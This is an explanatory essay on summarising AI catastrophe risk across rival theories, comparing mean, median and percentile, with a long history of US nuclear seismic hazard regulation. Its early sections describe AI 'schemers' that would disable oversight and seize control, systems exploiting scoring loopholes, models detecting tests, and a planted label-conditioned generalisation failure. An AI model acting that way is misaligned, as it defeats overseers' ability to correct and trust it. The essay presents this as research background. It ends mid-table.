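# Mean, median or percentile: how to summarise AI risk across rival theories

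## How rival theories of AI behaviour produce a spread of risk figures

Researchers who estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have no past catastrophes to count, so they have to reason from a theory of how a trained AI system will behave in untested conditions. The catastrophe is usually loss of control, in which people can no longer correct AI systems or switch them off, and the harm reaches the scale of a civilisation. Several theories exist, and they imply very different probabilities.

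An analyst who does not know which theory is right can weight each one by the probability that it is right, which produces a spread of risk figures. Anyone who wants to act on the spread has to summarise it, and the usual summaries (the mean, the median and the upper percentiles) can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Why experiments do not yet settle the matter

Developers train a modern AI system with an automatic procedure that adjusts it, over a great many tasks, towards whatever behaviour scores well. They then release it into use, or deployment, where it meets tasks and opportunities that were not in its training. A theory of AI behaviour has to connect the system's training to its behaviour in deployment.

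The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, distinguishes three accounts of what drives a trained system. The system may be a "fitness-seeker", whose final aim is to score well or to stay in use. It may be a "schemer", which tries to stay in use only because influence in deployment would serve some long-term goal. Or it may be a "kludge", a collection of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering the user. All three behave alike in training because each does whatever scores best. Each would exploit a loophole in the scoring, for instance, so a developer who catches a system doing this learns little about which account is true. In deployment, however, a schemer would have reason to disable oversight and eventually to take control by force, while a kludge would be unlikely to competently pursue a strategy so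 different from anything in its training.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, propose another account, the persona selection model. A language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so users interact with something like a character in a story. They leave open whether some source of agency lies outside the Assistant, and how this might change in future. In a shorter summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete. Its completeness matters for risk because the Assistant's good conduct doesn't guarantee anything about what lies outside it.

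Part of the difficulty is logical. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates it with an unknown rule that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number. The task is to predict what 0 gives after observing that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11.

The rule f(x) = x fits the three observations and gives 0 for an input of 0. Another rule takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19. It fits equally well, because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it gives 9 for an input of 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Preferring the simple rule therefore requires an assumption that the three observations cannot supply.

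Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for rules that a short program can compute with the help of information already available, so they do not treat all guesses as equally good. Evidence can therefore still change the weights given to theories of AI behaviour, and it rules out a theory that fails within the tested range. But where two theories agree throughout that range, their relative weights depend on prior assumptions, which are a large part of what researchers dispute.

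Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly if the question carries the label A and refuses if it carries the label B; "Bob" does the reverse. The model answered as each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and a tester who used only label A would have seen only this improvement. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the rewards had trained the model to act as Alice.

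In another version, the tasks were labelled by year. A model trained on tasks marked 2025 performed poorly on those marked 2026 and 2027, and more training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027 ones. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these characters deliberately and do not expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiment is evidence that a model can succeed in training yet behave differently elsewhere. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary systems, and they describe the science of it as still in its infancy.

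Tests of larger systems have their own weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that models can now often detect that somebody is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evaluations before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that the evidence so far makes loss of control only weakly plausible, but it attributes this to the immaturity of evaluation science, so this finding does not support the theories that predict a low risk.

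How much testing could ever establish depends on the kind of system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, arrange the cases in four groups:

- a bounded system that exists, which engineers can test directly;
- a system that exists but works in conditions too varied to test exhaustively, so that they can check the answer only in part (today's language models fit this description);
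- a system that does not yet exist but is of a known kind, which a licensing authority can judge from its predecessors and from mature theory;
- a system without predecessors or mature theory, for which only analogy, historical base rates and contested theoretical argument are available.

Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in the last group. Their example is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause human extinction. Nobody can check this claim, or the claim that the danger is negligible, against experience with similar systems.

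Governments and companies will probably have to decide before the theory matures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policy made on limited evidence may be ineffective or harmful, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Their decisions will depend on some judgement about which theories are likely, even if nobody writes it down.

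### The logic tree

Earthquake engineers have long worked with rival theories and sparse data. Their usual tool is the logic tree, a diagram that lists the rival branches at each uncertain step and gives each a weight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the method in *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). SSHAC stands for the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee.

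1. At each uncertain step, the analyst draws one branch for each rival theory and gives it a weight that reflects confidence in it. The weights at that step sum to 1.
2. The analyst takes every possible route through the tree and multiplies the weights along it. The product is the weight of the route.
3. For each route, the analyst calculates the risk that follows if everything on that route is true.

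The combined distribution is the set of risk figures from all the routes, each counted by its weight. In earthquake work, each figure is the hazard, the yearly frequency with which shaking at a site exceeds a given level. For AI, it would be a probability of catastrophe.

The first question in a tree for AI might be whether training leaves a system with long-term goals of its own. If it does, the second might be how well safeguards can contain that system. An analyst who gives 0.30 to "yes" on the first question and 0.10 to "hardly at all" on the second gives that route a weight of 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. Each complete route is then a theory with one weight and one risk, and it can be a single branch in a simpler tree.

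Weights can be treated as probabilities only if the branches exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The NRC concedes that both conditions are hard to meet in practice, because models of ground shaking, for example, often draw on overlapping records. Theories of AI behaviour meet them no better. A real system could be part schemer and part kludge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also warns that the model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main cause of them. An analyst can add a branch for "none of these", but then has to choose its risk without a theory to calculate it from.

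The calculation includes both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, in this case about which theory is right, and is expressed by the weights given to the theories. Aleatory uncertainty is whatever a theory treats as chance, and it sits inside each theory's branch of the calculation. A panel of the US National Research Council observes in *Treatment of Uncertainty* that the division between the two depends partly on the model the analyst picks. For example, an earthquake model that maps individual but poorly known faults treats as epistemic much of the uncertainty that a simpler model treats as chance.

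### An invented example with five theories

Suppose an analyst ends up with five theories, A to E. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real risk.

| Theory | Weight | Risk of catastrophe | Running total of weight | Weight × risk | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01% | 0.40 | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
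| C | 0.20 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| D | 0.07 | 10% | 0.97 | 0.7% | 25.6% |
| E | 0.03 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.8% | 65.8% |

The summaries have exact definitions.

- The mean risk is the sum over branches of weight times risk. With w for the weight of a branch and p for its risk, it is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … and so on through all the branches. Here it comes to 2.73%, or about 1 in 37.
- The median risk is the figure with half of the weight on branches at or below it. Counting upwards from the lowest risk, the running total passes 0.50 at theory B, so the median is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.
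- A percentile is the figure with a stated share of the weight at or below it. The running total passes 0.85 at theory C and 0.95 at theory D, so the 85th percentile is 1% and the 95th is 10%. Engineers often write "fractile", which means the same thing. The median is the 50th percentile.

With only five branches, the running total rises in jumps and seldom lands exactly on the share one wants. One then takes the lowest risk figure at which the total reaches or exceeds that share.

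The mean is 27 times the median and higher than the risk under theories A, B and C, which together have 90% of the weight. Theory E has 3% of the weight but accounts for about 66% of the mean.

This happens because the risks span several powers of ten and the weights do not. From A to E, the weight falls by a factor of about 13, while the risk rises by a factor of 6,000. Each branch contributes its weight multiplied by its risk, so E contributes 450 times as much as A. To make the two contributions equal, the analyst would have to cut E's weight to about 1 in 15,000, and few people can defend so precise a judgement about a contested theory.

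Small risk figures can barely lower the mean. If the analyst decided that theories A and B carried no risk, the mean would fall only from 2.73% to 2.70%. Theory E alone contributes 0.03 × 60%, or 1.8%, so the mean cannot be lower than that, however safe AI may be under the other four theories. When figures span several powers of ten, the largest ones mostly determine the arithmetic average, unless their weights are very small.

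### Risk figures are not outcomes

The combined distribution is a distribution of risk figures, which is easy to confuse with a distribution of outcomes. The distribution of outcomes in the example consists of only two probabilities. When the analyst averages over the theories, the catastrophe has a 2.73% probability of happening and a 97.27% probability of not happening.

The median of 0.1% is therefore a level of risk, not the middle outcome. The middle outcome is that no catastrophe happens, and that would still be so if the mean risk were 40%. The 95th percentile is also a level of risk, 10%, not a bad future with a one in twenty chance of happening. The true risk is above 10% only if theory E is right.

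Very different spreads can also have the same mean. A second analyst, certain of a single theory with a risk of 2.73%, would give the catastrophe the same probability as the first. But if an experiment ruled out theory E, and the first analyst scaled up the other weights in proportion, the first analyst's mean would drop to 0.96% while the second's stayed at 2.73%.

It is not settled which number, if any, should guide a decision. Nuclear regulators, who met the same problem with earthquake hazard, usually design for the mean. People who pool experts' forecasts sometimes average the odds on a logarithmic scale, which gives yet another figure. The choice of number can decide whether a system is allowed, even when everyone agrees on the weight given to each theory. Suppose a regulator sets a risk limit of 1% and forbids any activity whose estimated risk exceeds it. The regulator would allow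 the five-theory system if it used the median (0.1%) or the 85th percentile (1%), but would forbid the system if it used the mean (2.73%) or the 95th percentile (10%).

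## How nuclear regulators came to act on the mean

The difference between mean and median became a problem for American nuclear agencies in the late 1980s. Two large studies had estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear power plants, and their medians agreed fairly well but their means did not. The agencies took almost 20 years to settle their rules, and in that time they used a mean, a median and a substitute for the mean calculated from medians.

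### Two studies of the same plants

Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and geologists can seldom tie them to a known fault. One struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to assess how likely others were along the eastern seaboard. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, the NRC then paid for a study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a government laboratory, and recommended that the nuclear industry carry out an independent one. A group of utilities commissioned that second study from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

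Both studies amounted to large logic trees. For LLNL, 11 seismicity experts divided the region into zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size occur in each zone. Five ground-motion experts supplied models of how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. A computer then combined these opinions at random and, for each combination, calculated a hazard curve, which plots the hazard at every level of shaking. EPRI used six teams of earth scientists and three ground-motion models.

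The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the government's own nuclear sites, had to decide which study to use and asked the engineer C. Allin Cornell for help. His *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves* (1991) compared the two studies' results at about 70 sites. The medians were quite similar, but the means and the 15th and 85th percentiles were far apart.

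In a technical standard, *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), DOE found that the median hazards from the EPRI and LLNL studies generally differed by less than a factor of 2, but the spreads differed much more. At a ground acceleration of 0.2g (0.2 times the acceleration due to gravity), the 85th percentile was typically 3.5 times the median in EPRI's study and 11.2 times the median in LLNL's.

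The medians did not always agree. At two of the three sites shown in the National Research Council's *Introduction* to its review of later work on the problem, LLNL's median is well above EPRI's. In many cases, though, the means differed even more.

At the Savannah River Site, a DOE nuclear complex in South Carolina, the choice of summary affected how much shaking a designer had to plan for. The table gives DOE's figures for the peak ground acceleration with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being exceeded each year, read from each study's median, mean and 85th-percentile curves.

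| Study | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 0.10g | 0.13g | 0.19g |
| LLNL, all five ground-motion experts | 0.16g | 0.52g | 0.38g |
| LLNL, without expert 5 | 0.13g | 0.40g | 0.33g |

Depending on the study, a designer would prepare for 0.10g or 0.16g using the medians, and for 0.13g or 0.52g using the means. LLNL's mean is also higher than its own 85th percentile, and DOE found that this was generally true at the sites LLNL had evaluated.

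### Where the high means came from

Much of the suspicion fell on one of LLNL's ground-motion experts, identified in the documents only as LLNL-AE5. "AE" stands for "attenuation expert", and attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance. Instruments had recorded few strong earthquakes in the East, so AE5 built his model in two parts. The eastern part described how intensity, a measure of felt effects and damage, declines with distance. The Californian part converted intensity into ground acceleration.

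Risk Engineering, a consulting firm, objected that the Californian conversion might not hold in the East, where ground motion differs in frequency, duration and wave type. It also argued that the way AE5 joined the two parts biased the result. DOE reports that the model was also generally inconsistent with measurements from the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec. Risk Engineering recommended leaving AE5 out of hazard calculations.

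LLNL acknowledged that its results were extremely sensitive to AE5, especially for plants on rock. At DOE's site in Portsmouth, Ohio, which both studies treated as rock, removing him lowers the acceleration at a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year from 0.22g to 0.08g on the mean curve, but only from 0.05g to 0.04g on the median curve. According to DOE, LLNL thought the mean was a relatively poor choice for comparing sites because some combinations of assumptions in such an analysis are bound to produce true outliers.

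AE5's model only partly explains the high mean. It made less difference at Savannah River, which lies on deep soil. Without it, the mean there drops from 0.52g to 0.40g, which is still above the 85th percentile.

Another consulting firm, Jack Benjamin and Associates, traced the rest of the Savannah River mean to its sources. LLNL had calculated 2,750 hazard curves for the site. According to DOE's summary of the firm's findings, the highest curve accounted for 13% of the mean, and the highest 21 (0.8% of the curves) accounted for about half. In the invented example with five theories, theory E needed 3% of the weight to have a comparable effect.

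On the highest curve, shaking at Savannah River has a 1 in 7.6 chance of exceeding 0.25g each year. If shaking that strong came every eight years or so, people in South Carolina would have noticed. Yet if all 2,750 curves count equally, this one alone adds about 1 in 21,000 a year to the mean hazard.

The consultants linked some of the highest curves to the seismicity experts' estimates of how often earthquakes occur. According to DOE's account of Risk Engineering's review, one expert's estimates for earthquakes above magnitude 5 in the Charleston zone ranged from one every 20 days to one every 2,290 years.

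EPRI's lower figures were also open to doubt. The consultants had found inputs to the other study that were probably too high, but they also found inputs to EPRI's that were probably too low. One EPRI team gave the zone containing Savannah River a low probability of being active, and so did not fully account for earthquakes that had already happened nearby. EPRI may also have understated the uncertainty about shaking, because it used only three ground-motion models.

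### The pseudo-mean

DOE had defined its safety goals in terms of mean estimates, so it could not simply switch to the median. Its seismic working group still considered the mean the right summary in principle, but concluded that engineers should not use the mean curve from either study, because percentiles above about the 85th might not describe realistic earthquakes. DOE admitted that this was controversial but thought the doubt serious enough that those percentiles "should not dominate the choice of seismic input".

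The group's answer was a "pseudo-mean", an estimate of the mean that uses only the 15th to 85th percentiles. DOE also wanted equal caution at every site, which the raw means did not provide. Cornell had worked out a procedure the year before.

1. Use peak ground acceleration as the measure of shaking. Cornell saw technical reasons to prefer a measure tied to particular frequencies of vibration, but the two studies disagreed too much about how to estimate it.
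2. Find the acceleration on each study's median curve at the target hazard, for example 1 in 5,000 a year, and take the geometric average of the two (multiply them and take the square root).
3. Estimate how far the 85th percentile of the hazard lies above the median. EPRI's ratio was about 3.5, and LLNL's without AE5 was about twice that. The geometric average is √2 × 3.5, or about 5.
4. Turn that ratio into a ratio of mean to median. Cornell assumed that the hazard figures follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, the 85th percentile is roughly e^σ times the median and the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. A ratio of 5 gives σ = ln 5 = 1.61, so the mean is about 3.6 times the median.
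5. Turn the ratio of hazards into a ratio of accelerations. Hazard falls roughly as acceleration raised to a power b, which Cornell took as 3.5. To cover a mean hazard 3.6 times the median, a designer must therefore multiply the acceleration by 3.6^(1/3.5), or 1.44.

The value of b varies little across the eastern United States, so Cornell proposed skipping the last three steps and multiplying the acceleration from step 2 by 1.5 everywhere. Including AE5 would raise the ratio of mean to median hazard from 3.6 to 6.1, but the multiplier would rise only to 1.7. Hazard falls so steeply with acceleration that a large error in the mean hazard causes only a modest error in the strength of the building. If a regulator compares a probability of AI catastrophe directly with a risk limit, an error in that probability is not reduced in this way.

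The formulas in step 4 also show how a mean can exceed the 85th percentile without any arithmetic error. This happens when σ²/2 is greater than σ, which means that σ is greater than 2 and the 85th percentile is more than e², or about 7.4, times the median. EPRI's typical ratio of the 85th percentile to the median was 3.5, well below this threshold. LLNL's was 11.2 with AE5 and 7.2 without him, the latter just below the threshold.

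DOE adopted the procedure without AE5 but with larger multipliers than Cornell's: 1.65 for a hazard of 1 in 5,000 a year and 1.80 for hazards of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. At Savannah River the two medians, 0.10g and 0.13g, have a geometric average of 0.114g. Multiplying this by 1.65 gives a pseudo-mean of 0.19g, which is between EPRI's mean of 0.13g and LLNL's mean without AE5 of 0.40g. Sites could instead keep the values from an older set of studies, which also gave 0.19g for Savannah River.

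An intermediate draft put AE5 back into the calculation. One reviewer complained in DOE's published comments that this raised the pseudo-mean acceleration by 25 to 40% because of outlying results, and DOE took him out again. Preliminary results from a new LLNL study of Savannah River supported leaving him out, since the revised mean was closer to the pseudo-mean calculated without him. The comparison covered only one site, and DOE expected the details to differ elsewhere.

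Another reviewer raised a more basic objection, asking DOE how "numerical manipulations" of the curves could provide a solid basis for design if the geological inputs and the treatment of uncertainty were known to be faulty.

The objection has some force, because the pseudo-mean still depends on an upper tail, which is inferred from the middle of the distribution instead of calculated directly. In a lognormal distribution with Cornell's σ of 1.61, the top 16% of the weight supplies about 73% of the mean. The extremes contribute less than they did in LLNL's results. The top 0.8% supplies about a fifth of the mean, whereas LLNL's 21 highest curves supplied half. DOE was assuming that experts' judgements about the middle were reliable enough to determine the size of the tail.

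### Asking the experts again

DOE intended the pseudo-mean to last about two years, while better studies were under way. In 1987, LLNL had examined its disagreement with EPRI and found that the two groups had used different ground-motion models and different minimum earthquake sizes, and that only LLNL had corrected for local soil. The two groups' programs gave similar answers when they received identical inputs. These findings did not explain why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

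The answer lay largely in how LLNL had questioned its experts. Seismologists describe the frequency of earthquakes with the formula log N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. (This b is not the one in Cornell's fifth step.) In the 1980s LLNL asked its experts by questionnaire for values of a and b, with a range of uncertainty for each. Sobel explains that this method could produce unrealistically high rates of large earthquakes.

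In an invented example, an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 0.9, which imply an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more once in 2,000 years. The expert also considers a = 3.5 and b = 0.7 possible. Each value may be reasonable alone, but together they imply such an earthquake every 25 years, 80 times as often. They also imply five earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, instead of one every four years. The expert could have checked this against the records, but the questionnaire never displayed the combination.

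In 1992 and 1993 LLNL changed how it questioned its experts. Interviewers met each seismicity expert in person and supplied graphs of recorded earthquakes, along with the rates implied by the expert's earlier answers. They then asked directly for a median and bounds for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. For ground motion, LLNL held a workshop on the latest research, then interviewed the experts individually and asked how much shaking they expected from particular earthquakes at particular distances.

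Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their ranges of uncertainty became much narrower. The mean hazard at 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The new questions about seismicity accounted for a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion answers for between no change and a factor of 10, depending on the site.

The revision also made the relation between the mean, median and 85th percentile less unusual. For the first five plants in Sobel's tables, at an acceleration of about 0.15g, the revised mean is between 2 and 3.6 times the median and lies below the 85th percentile. According to the National Research Council, the LLNL and EPRI means had differed by orders of magnitude but now differed only by small factors, which it considered satisfactory given the uncertainties.

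This is good evidence that a faulty method of questioning had inflated the old means, but weaker evidence that the new ones were correct. LLNL knew which answers looked suspicious when it went back to the experts, and a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate. Estimates of the hazard at many eastern plants later rose again when seismologists improved their models of ground motion.

The episode also produced the SSHAC guidelines. The NRC, DOE and EPRI had set up SSHAC to reconcile the two studies, but LLNL found the main cause of their disagreement while the committee was still being assembled. The sponsors therefore gave it the broader task of recommending how any such study should obtain and combine expert judgements. Its report appeared in 1997, and the NRC's 2012 guidelines on logic trees explain how to apply it.

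Analysts of AI risk could copy the method of questioning more easily than the check against data, because they have nothing like the seismologists' 300 years of earthquake records for testing an implausible branch.

### From a median rule to a mean rule

DOE went back to the ordinary mean once the revised figures were available. Its *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (1995) requires designers to use the mean hazard curve and allows them to average EPRI's mean directly with LLNL's revised one. DOE cancelled the pseudo-mean standard in 2001.

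The NRC, by contrast, first wrote the median into its guidance. In its 1997 Regulatory Guide 1.165, it told applicants how to choose the "safe-shutdown earthquake" for a new plant. This is the level of shaking that the plant must withstand without losing the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely. The calculation uses the median twice, as Chokshi, Kenneally and colleagues describe in *Guidance on Design Ground Motion for Critical Facilities*.

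The NRC took a group of recently licensed plants and used each plant's median hazard curve to find the yearly probability of shaking stronger than the plant's design level. The median of these probabilities, 1 in 100,000, became the "reference probability". A new plant had to be designed for the shaking that its own median curve gave at that probability.

The NRC arrived at 1 in 100,000 by measuring existing plants, not by working out what risk was acceptable. It asked new plants to match the existing ones to stay consistent with recent licensing decisions. A median can serve as well as a mean for this comparison if the gap between the two is similar at the old sites and the new one. If the gap differs, matching the medians can leave the means unequal. In the licensing of PFS, a proposed store for spent nuclear fuel in Utah, objectors disputed how the NRC staff had related median to mean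 probabilities at the store and at reactors in the East.

A benchmark taken from existing plants also moves when the science changes. The NRC's *Issue 199* explains that in 2004 preliminary work by the US Geological Survey suggested the reference probability for the original group had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 6 or 7 in 100,000. It rose because seismologists had new models of ground motion, although the plants were the same. The NRC could have kept the old benchmark and demanded much stronger new plants, or recalculated it and accepted a higher estimated hazard.

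The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208, *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), offered an alternative based on how a plant should perform. It sets a target mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for the onset of significant inelastic deformation, the point at which a structure begins to bend permanently but has not yet failed. Designers start from shaking with a mean hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, and margins in the design are meant to make damage ten times less frequent than that.

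Both guides use the figure of 1 in 100,000, but in 1997 it was the median frequency of shaking beyond the design level, and in 2007 it was the mean frequency at which damage begins. The NRC gave practical reasons for the new approach. It wanted to use updated models of earthquakes and soil, and it wanted plants in different regions to perform about equally well. A target for the frequency of damage also needs a single overall probability, which the mean provides.

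The NRC used means again when it reviewed running plants. In 2010 it combined three sets of mean hazard curves, from EPRI, LLNL and the US Geological Survey, with estimates of how much shaking each of 96 eastern and central reactors could withstand. The estimated chance of earthquake damage to the core was at or below 1 in 10,000 a year for every reactor, so the NRC saw no immediate safety concern. But at some plants the estimated risk had risen enough to justify further study. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the NRC asked the operators of every American nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard.

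The rules for Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for nuclear waste in Nevada, went through a similar change from median to mean. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to set limits on radiation doses for up to a million years. For the first 10,000 years, it limited the mean of the projected doses to 15 millirem a year. In 2005 it proposed limiting the median to 350 millirem a year for the remaining period. The final rule of 2008 lowered that limit to 100 millirem and applied it to the mean instead.

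## The argument for acting on the mean

The standard argument for the mean compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent on average. It has four premises.

1. Exactly one of the theories is true, and the weight of each theory is the probability that it is the true one.
2. If a theory is true, the probability of catastrophe is the risk on its branch.
3. A catastrophe causes the same loss, L, whichever theory is true. Without a catastrophe there is no loss.
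4. The decision-maker should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The price of a precaution counts as a loss.

Take one theory with weight w and risk p. The probability that this theory is true and a catastrophe also happens is w × p, so the theory adds w × p × L to the expected loss. Over all the theories, this gives:

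expected loss = w₁p₁L + w₂p₂L + … = L × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is the mean risk, and the formula uses nothing else about the spread of risk figures. Two analysts with the same mean should therefore make the same choice, even if their medians and percentiles differ widely.

In the invented example with five theories, suppose the loss L is 100 units and a precaution that removes all the risk costs 1 unit. Without the precaution, the expected loss at the mean risk of 2.73% is 2.73 units, so the precaution is worth buying. An analyst who used the median risk of 0.1% would calculate an expected loss of 0.1 units and refuse to buy it.

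In 10,000 separate decisions with these weights and risks, Theory E would be true in about 300, and 180 of those would end in catastrophe. Theory D would add 70 catastrophes, C 20, B 3 and A less than one. The total would be about 273 catastrophes and a loss of 27,300, whereas buying the precaution every time would cost 10,000. An analyst using the median risk would expect only 10 catastrophes.

The 10,000 repetitions are only an aid to counting, since nobody will face the same decision about AI that many times. For a single decision, the argument relies on consistency. Someone who would pay 1 to avoid a 2.73% chance of losing 100 in an ordinary lottery should pay the same when the 2.73% is an average across five theories.

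McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) reached the same conclusion for earthquakes in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*. (Cornell is the engineer who worked out the pseudo-mean for DOE.) They hold that the mean is "always preferable" to a percentile when a decision needs a single figure for the hazard. They argue that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

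If probability measures degree of belief, it covers both ignorance about which theory is true and chance within a theory, so an analyst can multiply the probability of each theory by the probability of the outcome under that theory. Cost-benefit analysis uses the mean because it compares costs with expected losses, as in the formula above. Safety goals often limit the total risk from several causes. An analyst can add the mean risk from each cause to get the mean total risk, which does not generally work with medians.

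Suppose three independent faults could damage a plant. For each fault, an engineer gives a weight of 0.6 to a theory on which it never causes damage, and 0.4 to a theory on which it does so once in 100,000 years. The median for each fault is zero, so the three medians add up to zero. But the probability that all three faults are harmless is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and the median of the total is once in 100,000 years. The three means add up to 1.2 times in 100,000 years, which is the mean of the total.

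Most earthquake engineers use the mean. *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023) attributes this partly to convenience, since the mean is the easiest summary to compute and to include in a comparison of economic losses. Some designers use a high percentile instead. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) gives two examples of how a design can allow for uncertainty, using the mean or the 84th percentile.

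### How percentiles depend on labels

*Treatment of Uncertainty*, written by a National Research Council panel, gives a separate argument for the mean that does not depend on losses. The argument concerns the division between epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) and aleatory uncertainty (chance).

The panel illustrates this with a coin flip. Before the flip, all the uncertainty is due to chance. Once the coin has landed, but before anyone looks, there is just as much uncertainty, now due to ignorance. A rational person should accept the same bets at both times, because nobody has learnt anything in between.

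The mean passes this test and the median fails it, as a die roll shows. Suppose a person loses money if the die lands on six. Before the roll there is one branch with a risk of 1 in 6, so the mean and the median are both 1 in 6. After the roll, but before the person sees the result, there are two branches. One has a risk of 100% and a weight of 1/6, and the other has a risk of zero and a weight of 5/6. The mean is still 1 in 6, but the median is now zero. Someone who acted on the median would buy insurance before the roll and refuse it afterwards.

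Earthquake models raise the same difficulty. A model of poorly known faults attributes much of the uncertainty to ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), where a simpler model attributes it to chance. According to the panel, the mean hazard would be about the same in both models, but every percentile, including the median, would differ. A decision based on percentiles therefore depends on what the panel calls an "essentially arbitrary choice" of how much uncertainty to label as epistemic.

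The choice would be just as open for AI. Developers start each training run from random settings, so one researcher might think luck decides whether a run produces a schemer, while another might think it depends on a fixed but unknown fact about the training method. The table gives the five theories different labels but leaves every probability unchanged.

| How the analyst labels the uncertainty | Branches | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
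|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: one of A to E is true of every training run | 5 | 2.73% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Mixed: either A is true, or each run turns out like B, C, D or E by chance | 2 | 2.73% | 4.55% | 4.55% |
| Chance: each run turns out like A, B, C, D or E by chance | 1 | 2.73% | 2.73% | 2.73% |
| Ignorance throughout: unknown facts already settle whether a catastrophe will happen | 2 | 2.73% | 0% | 0% |

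In the mixed case, theories B to E merge into one branch with a weight of 0.60. They contribute 2.73% to the mean, so the branch's risk is 2.73% divided by 0.60, or 4.55%. This is also the median, because theory A has a weight of 0.40. In the last row, one branch has a risk of 100% and a weight of 2.73%, and the other has no risk. That row is extreme, but *Treatment of Uncertainty* considers it reasonable to regard all or most of the uncertainty in an earthquake study as ignorance.

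A regulator who compared the median with a 1% risk limit would allow the system under the labels in the top and bottom rows and forbid it under the other two. The regulator would forbid it under all four if they used the mean.

The mean is the only summary immune to this kind of relabelling. When an analyst merges all the branches into one, the risk on that branch is the mean risk across the original branches. Any sensible summary of a single branch is the risk on it, so a summary that stays the same when branches merge must equal the mean.

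Defenders of percentiles can reply that the labels are less arbitrary than this suggests. *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* accepts that they depend on how much a model simplifies the world, but finds them unambiguous once the analyst has chosen a level of simplification. Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, ask analysts to state that level clearly so that users know what the range of epistemic uncertainty represents. They also warn that when a model is highly simplified, the true hazard will generally fall outside that range, though many users assume otherwise.

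A regulator could therefore prescribe a level of simplification, which would give every percentile a definite value. This would stop analysts from choosing labels to suit themselves. But the result would still depend on the level prescribed, and AI researchers have no established models on which a regulator could base that choice.

The panel also saw a practical advantage in the mean. Engineers can calculate it without sorting the uncertainties into two kinds, and they often come close to it by using only their best estimates for the earthquake and shaking models. That shortcut would badly underestimate the mean in the five-theory example, where the most likely theory, A, has a risk of 0.01% and the true mean is about 270 times higher. The panel did not think the mean was always enough, and made an exception for estimates likely to change during the life of a project.

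### Mean risk and mean reduction in risk

The precaution in the example removed all the risk, whichever theory was true. Few real precautions would. If q is the risk that remains under a theory after the precaution, the expected loss that the precaution prevents is:

L × [w₁(p₁ − q₁) + w₂(p₂ − q₂) + …]

The quantity in brackets is the mean reduction in risk, and it can be much smaller than the mean risk. The table compares some precautions, each with a price of 1.

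| Effect of the precaution | Expected loss prevented | Worth buying? |
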